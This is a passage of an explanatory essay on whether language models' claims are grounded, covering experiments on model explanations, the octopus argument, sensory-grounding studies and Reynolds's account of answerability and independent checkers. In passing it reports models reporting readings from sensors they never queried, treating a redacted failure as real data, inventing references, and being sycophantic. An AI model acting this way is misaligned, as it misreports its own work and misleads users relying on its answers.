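A single explanation can also be coherent, with each step leading sensibly to the next. *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* reports two experiments on whether such explanations match what happens. Its author, the computer scientist Camilo Chacón Sartori, mainly used Claude Opus 4.5, with GPT-5.2 as a check.

In one experiment, the model's task was to make ten small programs run faster. It received indirect measurements from the processor, such as how often data was missing from fast memory, and chose one of 12 instructions for the compiler, the software that turns a program into machine code. It also had to explain what the change would do. In the other experiment, the model adjusted the training of a small image classifier by choosing among 24 changes to settings such as the learning rate. It received direct measurements,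 such as the training error.

| Task | Actions that improved the result | Explanations that matched the data |
|---|---|---|
| Compiler settings | 72% | 41% |
| Training settings | 60% | 90% |

In one compiler case, the model predicted that its change would lower the rate at which data was missing from fast memory. The program ran up to 1.3 per cent faster, but that rate stayed at about 22.2 per cent, so the improvement must have had another cause. In one training case, the model correctly identified the choice of optimiser, the rule for adjusting the weights, as the source of instability. But when it limited the size of the adjustments, the error on held-out images rose from 0.77 to 1.17.

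The figures are less reliable than they look. Chacón Sartori estimates an uncertainty of 10 to 15 percentage points in the share of explanations that match. A match means only that the measurement changed as predicted, which can happen by coincidence. An appendix gives an average success rate for compiler actions of 33.3 per cent when the model could see its last five attempts and 20 per cent when it could see its last ten. Chacón Sartori doesn't reconcile these rates with the 72 per cent. He describes ten rounds of decisions in the training experiment, so 60 and 90 per cent may mean six and nine out of ten.

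#### What the experiments show about the theories

Chacón Sartori argues that the compiler results count against coherentism, because the explanations were coherent but mostly wrong about the cause. However, he treated coherence as constant instead of measuring it, because the required format made the model connect its observations, hypothesis and action. The experiment therefore can't show whether more coherent explanations match the data more often than less coherent ones.

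BonJour's standard also applies to a whole system of beliefs, not to one chain of reasoning. After the change, the system would include the prediction that the miss rate would fall, the observation that it hadn't, and the unexplained fact that the program ran faster. BonJour counts unexplained anomalies against coherence, so by his standard the model should give up or revise its explanation. The result is a good objection to trusting an explanation because it reads well, but few coherentists recommend doing that.

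He argues against foundationalism by pointing to the training experiment, where direct measurements supported the model's explanations, yet 40 per cent of its actions failed. But foundationalism is a theory of what justifies beliefs, and it doesn't imply that people with justified beliefs will act successfully. A doctor can have excellent evidence that a patient has a certain disease and still choose a treatment that doesn't work. The belief that the treatment will work needs its own evidence, and it can be justified but false.

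Chacón Sartori concludes that an artificial system also needs a proper link between explanation and action, so that it acts because of what it has correctly understood. That is a reasonable requirement for trusting a system to act, but the success rates don't show that the link was missing, since an action based on a wrong explanation can succeed by luck and one based on a correct explanation can fail. Researchers could test the link by replacing the model's diagnosis with a different one before it chooses an action and checking whether its choice changes to match.

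## What lack of perception changes

A set of claims can be coherent without any connection to the world. People get that connection through their senses, but a model trained on text gets only what people wrote after using theirs. Some philosophers and linguists therefore doubt that its words mean anything. Even if its words have meaning, the model may not have good evidence for what it writes.

### The octopus argument and its critics

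A well-known argument that language models can't learn meaning comes from the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*. In their thought experiment, two English speakers on neighbouring desert islands exchange telegraph messages through an undersea cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and can't observe either island, but it learns which signals tend to follow which. One day it cuts the cable and starts answering messages itself. Bender and Koller argue that the octopus can't learn what the signals mean, because it has access only to their form, and that a language model is in the same position.

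Bender and Koller expected a practical question, such as how to build a coconut catapult, to reveal that the octopus had replaced one of the castaways. Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that language models now often answer such questions plausibly, so they consider a version in which the castaways may never notice the switch. The argument then rests only on the intuition that the octopus's messages mean nothing beyond what the castaways read into them.

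Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, challenge that intuition by asking how human words come to refer. Suppose Luke has read only one sentence about the mathematician Peano, which claims that he proved arithmetic incomplete, and Luke texts this to a friend. The text is false because Gödel proved it, not Peano. Luke's word "Peano" must therefore refer to Peano, even though his one substantial belief about Peano is true only of Gödel. If ants happened to trace the same letters in the sand, the letters would refer to nobody. Luke's word refers because he took it from a community whose use of the name goes back to Peano. In the same way, people who can't tell an elm from a beech still refer to elms when they say "elm".

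The words in a model's training text have histories of this kind too, so receiving only strings of characters doesn't show that a model's words fail to refer. Mandelkern and Linzen think the question is whether a model belongs to the community that uses the words. Belonging may require an implicit intention to use words as others do, and they leave open whether models have one. They imagine Izzy, a man isolated since birth in a sensory deprivation chamber, who communicates only through a text screen. If he learned to write competent messages about Peano, most people would presumably accept that he was referring to Peano.

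Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguish several kinds of grounding. Sensorimotor grounding links a word to sights, sounds and movements, such as "football" to the feel of kicking. Relational grounding links it to other words, and communicative grounding links it to an understanding that speakers share. All three connect representations to one another, but they don't explain how any representation comes to be about the world.

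One thought experiment, meant to show that sensory links aren't enough, involves an implant that records everything a person sees, hears and does. A model trained to predict the next few seconds of millions of such recordings would connect "football" to pitches and kicks in great detail. But like a text model, it would have learned only from data that people produced through their own contact with the world.

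On one view, reference usually needs two things. A system's internal states must carry information about the world, as smoke does about fire, and learning or selection must have given them the function of carrying it, which makes it possible for them to be wrong. Text carries information about the world because people wrote it in response to the world, and training that rewards truthful replies could give a model's states the required function. *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'* (Cojocariu, 2026) agrees that reference is the relevant kind of grounding but maintains that the problem remains unsolved. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (Havlík, 2023) asks what reference achieves if it isn't evidence that a model understands language.

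Chalmers (2024), in *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?*, questions the broader assumption that a thinker must have had senses at some point. He describes a "pure thinker", with no senses or mental imagery, that thinks only about arithmetic and proves that there are infinitely many primes. Such a being seems conceivable, so Chalmers argues that it is possible unless there is a reason to think otherwise. One possible reason is the theory that all concepts depend on sensory experience, but he thinks the evidence favours a weaker theory, on which "red" may depend on it but "two" does not. He doesn't claim that language models think, and he accepts that a being without senses would be limited in what it could think about.

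Even if the critics of the octopus argument are right, they have not shown that a model has evidence for its claims. Luke refers to Peano but is wrong about him because he trusted one false sentence. The octopus might mean what the castaways mean by "coconut" and still not know whether one fell on the hut this morning, unless somebody mentions it over the cable. Recorded perception has the same limit, since a model trained on a million people's sensory recordings up to last Friday would need more recent information to know whether the bridge is open today.

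### What text can teach about the senses

Text contains a good deal of information about how things look and where they are. In experiments described by Coelho Mollo and Millière, Patel and Pavlick (2022) gave GPT-3 the numerical codes for some colours, such as 255, 0, 0 for red, and asked for the codes of others. GPT-3 did well, which suggests that it had learned roughly how colours relate to one another from its training text. It also learned to use words such as "left" and "north" in small grids of text characters after seeing only some of them matched to positions, and it still did well when the researchers rotated the grids. Web pages list colour codes, so GPT-3 may have recalled some of the colour answers, but recall is a less likely explanation for its results on the rotated grids.

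*Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features of human concepts* (Qihui Xu and colleagues, 2025) compares people's and models' ratings of about 4,400 words to find what models learn less well from text. Some ratings had little to do with the senses, such as how pleasant a word is. Others concerned how far people experience something through a sense such as smell, or through an action of the hands or feet. The models' ratings were closest to people's on the non-sensory features, less close on the sensory ones and least close on the motor ones. Models also trained on images came closer to people on visual features.

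This is good evidence that models learn less from text about bodily action than about how pleasant or abstract something is. It is weaker evidence that images made the difference on visual features, because models trained with images usually differ from text-only ones in other ways. The ratings also describe what people generally associate with a word, so a model could match them perfectly and still have no evidence about whether the roses in a particular garden have any scent.

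People who are born blind are a useful comparison because they learn much of what they know about colour through language. In *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults*, Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019) had blind and sighted people sort animals by shape, skin texture and colour. The groups largely agreed on shape and texture but not on colour, even though sighted people found colour easiest to put into words. The researchers concluded that blind people seem to work out how an animal looks from what kind of animal it is, rather than mainly memorising descriptions.

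*Shared understanding of color among sighted and blind adults* (Kim, Aheimer and colleagues, 2021) found that blind adults were less likely than sighted adults to say that bananas are yellow, but reasoned about colour in much the same way. For example, both groups thought two bananas or two stop signs were more likely to share a colour than two cars.

These studies are strong evidence against the view that understanding colour requires sight. They are weaker evidence about language models, because blind people have other senses, handle objects and can ask questions about them. A model may even have the opposite strengths to blind people, because its training text mentions yellow bananas thousands of times.

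A model can learn to represent something that its training data never shows directly. Kenneth Li and colleagues (2023), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a model on lists of moves in Othello, a game in which players place discs on a grid and flip their opponent's. The model learned to predict legal moves without being given the rules or a picture of the board. A classifier could then read the position of the discs from the model's internal states. When the researchers changed those states to represent a different position, the predicted moves changed to match. This showed that the model was using its representation of the board to predict moves, which the classifier alone could not have shown.

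Reynolds (2026), in *Grounding Without Corrective Control*, considers Othello the strongest case of this kind and explains why it doesn't generalize very far. The list of moves determines where every disc is, but text written last year doesn't determine whether a bridge is open today, so a model could learn everything the text implies and still not know this.

### What training text cannot supply

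Today's date is the simplest fact that a model can't learn in training. A model may recall that the bridge opened in 1931, but it needs the current year to work out the bridge's age. Developers can write the date into the context. Otherwise the model has to guess from its training text, and it will tend to guess a year that has already passed. Training can't supply current local conditions either. If old reports describe ice on the bridge in one January out of three, the model has a reasonable starting probability for ice this January, but it can't tell from those reports whether there is ice this morning.

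Some facts are unknown until someone measures them. Reynolds's example is the sentence "The sample contains 3.2 mg of lead." A calibrated instrument might have produced the figure, or a model might have written it because laboratory reports contain figures like it. The sentence means the same thing in both cases and might be true in both, but only the instrument's figure would have been different if the sample had contained more lead.

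A model also can't learn the effects of its own actions from training text. If it writes a program, it can predict whether the program will work, but it needs a test result to find out. If it reports a fault to the bridge authority, it needs a receipt to know that the report arrived.

The model can get this information without anything like eyes or ears, because the date, a test result and a sensor reading can all reach it as text. Image input doesn't guarantee grounding, since an image can be a year old, and the Stanford study *Mirage* found that a model can describe an image nobody attached. To ground a claim, the model needs a source that changes when the fact changes and that reaches the model before it answers.

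### Inherited and live answerability

In a preprint dated 14 August 2026, Reynolds explains what allows a model's errors to be corrected. He examines an "arrangement", which is a model together with any prompts, documents, tools, sensors, checkers and reviewers that can affect a particular answer. An answer is answerable to a fact if a mismatch between the two can influence what the arrangement produces, accepts or later withdraws.

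A model can inherit answerability through training, which Reynolds calls "derivative answerability". Suppose surveyors remeasured a bridge over the years and editors corrected its opening date in guidebooks. A model trained on the corrected text benefits from their work, but the benefit depends on what people were correcting the text to match. Propagandists also revise their work, often to persuade an audience or please a party. A model trained on propaganda inherits the results of those revisions, so training on human writing is not enough by itself to give a model derivative answerability.

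Live answerability requires that a new mismatch can still change the answer. Once training is over, this morning's closure can't change the model's weights. Reynolds discusses a case that seems to fall between the two. Developers often train models by running the models' code against tests or checking their proofs with a program. During that training, the checker can find errors and the developers' software can adjust the model to reduce them. A deployed model keeps what it gained but usually no longer has the checker, so it may be very good at arithmetic and still be unable to find out whether today's traffic figure is right.

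Training on human ratings also corrects a model, but Reynolds expects it to improve accuracy mainly where raters have good evidence, such as records they can check replies against. He describes sycophancy as accurately tracking the wrong target.

An answerable system still may not be able to correct itself. For what he calls "corrective control", Reynolds requires five features along one connected path:

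- **Access to the target:** changes in the relevant fact reach the arrangement.
- **Detectability:** the arrangement can register a mismatch by comparing its answer with some standard.
- **Independent checking:** the check doesn't simply repeat the error that it is supposed to find.
- **Attribution:** the mismatch is specific enough to show what needs changing.
- **Effective uptake:** the arrangement can improve the answer soon enough for it to matter.

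Reynolds illustrates uptake with a thermometer connected to a separate monitor. The monitor detects that the thermometer has drifted and raises alerts, but everyone ignores them, so the readings stay wrong even though the first four features are present. Each feature must meet a minimum, above which it can be stronger or weaker. Reynolds doesn't combine the features into a score, because a more independent checker, for example, might give a less specific account of what went wrong.

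#### Three ways of claiming that the bridge is open

Suppose a bridge closed at seven this morning. At eight, a commuter asks a language model about it, and the model is about to write "The bridge is open today." The model might have only what it learned in training, or it might also have access to the city's closures page or a traffic sensor.

| Feature | Recall | Retrieved closures page | Live traffic sensor |
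|---|---|---|---|
| Access to the target | None, because the closure came after training | Yes, once staff have updated the page | Yes, if the sensor is working |
| Detectability | The model has nothing current to compare with its answer | The model can compare the page with its answer | The model can compare the reading with its answer |
| Independent checking | A second answer comes from the same weights | Staff make different errors from the model | The sensor fails in different ways from the model |
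| Attribution | Nothing shows what is wrong | Good if the entry names the bridge and the times | Weaker, because "vehicles: 0" could mean a closure, a quiet hour or a fault |
| Effective uptake | No news of the closure exists for the model to act on | Yes, if the page changes the answer | Yes, if the software waits for the reading and the model uses it |

With recall alone, the model can't reveal the closure, even if asked to think harder or answer ten times. The other two arrangements can reveal it, but a single missing feature can prevent this. In Gurram's experiments, the software sometimes ended a run before sending the model's tool call, so the model had no access to the target. In tests by Sethi and colleagues, the model received a failed result but sometimes treated "[REDACTED]" as the value it had requested. A prompt requiring a status line nearly eliminated this detection failure.

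In the arrangement in the last column, the sensor can correct the model, but there is no check on the sensor itself. If the sensor keeps reporting normal flow after a fault, the model will repeat the error. This is why Reynolds separates receiving a perceptual input from having a calibrated measurement. Adding the city's page would help, as long as the city doesn't fill it with data from the same sensor.

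#### How much an independent check helps

Reynolds measures a checker's independence by how often the checker repeats the model's error when the model is wrong. As with agreement between models, a checker's agreement is stronger evidence when its errors are independent. But an independent checker also disputes more of the model's correct answers.

The independent checker makes agreement much more trustworthy, but it also disputes 160 of the model's correct answers instead of 40. In both cases, when the model and the checker disagree, each is right half the time, so a system that always switched to the checker's answer would be no more accurate. The system needs another source, such as the bridge authority's records, to decide between them. Reynolds therefore counts harmful interventions as well as the errors a checker catches.

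### Which predictions have been tested

Reynolds's main prediction is that each addition to a model should help only where it supplies something the task needs. He hasn't tested his predictions on real systems, but he proposes an experiment with two sets of medical questions. The answers to the first set are in guidelines or hospital records, while the second set requires a current observation or measurement of the patient. Retrieval should mostly help with the first set, and a measuring tool should mostly help with the measurement questions in the second. If retrieval alone helped about equally with both sets, that would count against his account.

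He also proposes comparing a checker from the model's own family with one that other developers trained separately, with the two matched for accuracy and information. Another test would compare a frozen copy of a record with a live connection to it, both when the record changes and when it doesn't. So far he has run the proposed analysis only on simulated data. This can show whether the analysis would detect an advantage he built into the simulation, but he acknowledges that it can't show that real systems behave that way.

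Some existing results fit the account. Reynolds cites a 2021 study in which retrieval reduced hallucinations in conversation and a 2023 study in which vision models described objects that weren't in the picture. Voting over a model's answers brings large gains in mathematics but no consistent improvement on questions whose answers a program can't check. But Reynolds already knew the findings he cites, so they support the account less than a successful prediction would.

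A simpler theory, that systems do better when they receive more information relevant to the task, makes many of the same predictions. For example, it also predicts that documents help with records and sensors help with measurements. Reynolds concedes that the theory could fit any result if "information" is defined loosely enough. He suggests defining both theories in advance and testing which better predicts how systems perform with new combinations of tools and tasks. If the simpler theory does equally well, he can no longer claim that his account is useful for prediction.

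The effect of the status line slightly favours Reynolds, because the model did better without learning anything more about the value it was looking for. However, the prompt described what a failed result looks like, and a defender of the simpler theory could count that as relevant information. Reynolds's conceptual point doesn't depend on the outcome of these tests. A model's words can refer to the bridge even when news of this morning's closure cannot affect its answer.

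### People also rely on testimony

People learn most of what they know about the world from others. Most have never been near enriched uranium but can still talk about it, and Coelho Mollo and Millière use this example to argue that a language model is one more link in a chain of testimony. The comparison works well for meaning and also answers part of the worry about evidence. Philosophers disagree about whether people need independent grounds for trusting testimony, but anyone who accepts a guidebook's date of 1931 for a bridge can't reasonably reject the same date from a model just because the model has never seen the bridge, and seeing it wouldn't usually reveal the year.

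Reynolds replies that a model inherits the products of testimony without taking part in it as an ordinary speaker or hearer does. He also thinks training preserves broad patterns better than the exact quotations, names and record numbers that people use to check a claim. A text-only model could therefore write accurately about a well-documented subject and still invent its references, and retrieval should help especially with the references. This may partly explain fabricated citations, which the argument from rare facts explains badly. But people forget their sources too, and many adults could name the capital of Australia without remembering who told them.

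A more important difference is that people often come across evidence against what they have heard, even when they aren't checking it. A commuter who wrongly believes that the bridge is open will find out when he reaches the lowered barrier. Izzy, like a model without tools, would remain mistaken until somebody told him on his screen about the closure, although he might use the word "bridge" as competently as anyone.

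How much a lack of perception matters depends on the claim. A historian who studies a bridge that collapsed in the Middle Ages can't observe it either. She can look for new documents and examine the ink and paper of old ones, and a model with search and image input can do some of this too. For a claim about this morning's traffic on a bridge still in use, someone at home in another city has no better evidence than a model without tools, and worse evidence than a model with a live feed. But that person normally knows they haven't seen the bridge today, whereas models have reported readings from sensors they never queried.

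Tools don't entirely remove the difference. A driver notices a barrier without looking for one, while a chatbot usually consults a traffic service only after someone asks a question and the model selects that tool. If the model answers from recall instead, the commuter discovers the closure on reaching the barrier. Other commuters may get the same wrong answer unless someone reports the closure and the report is in the model's context when they ask. Developers could reduce this problem by having the transport authority's software send closure alerts to the chatbot automatically, so that the model receives them even when it wouldn't have requested them.
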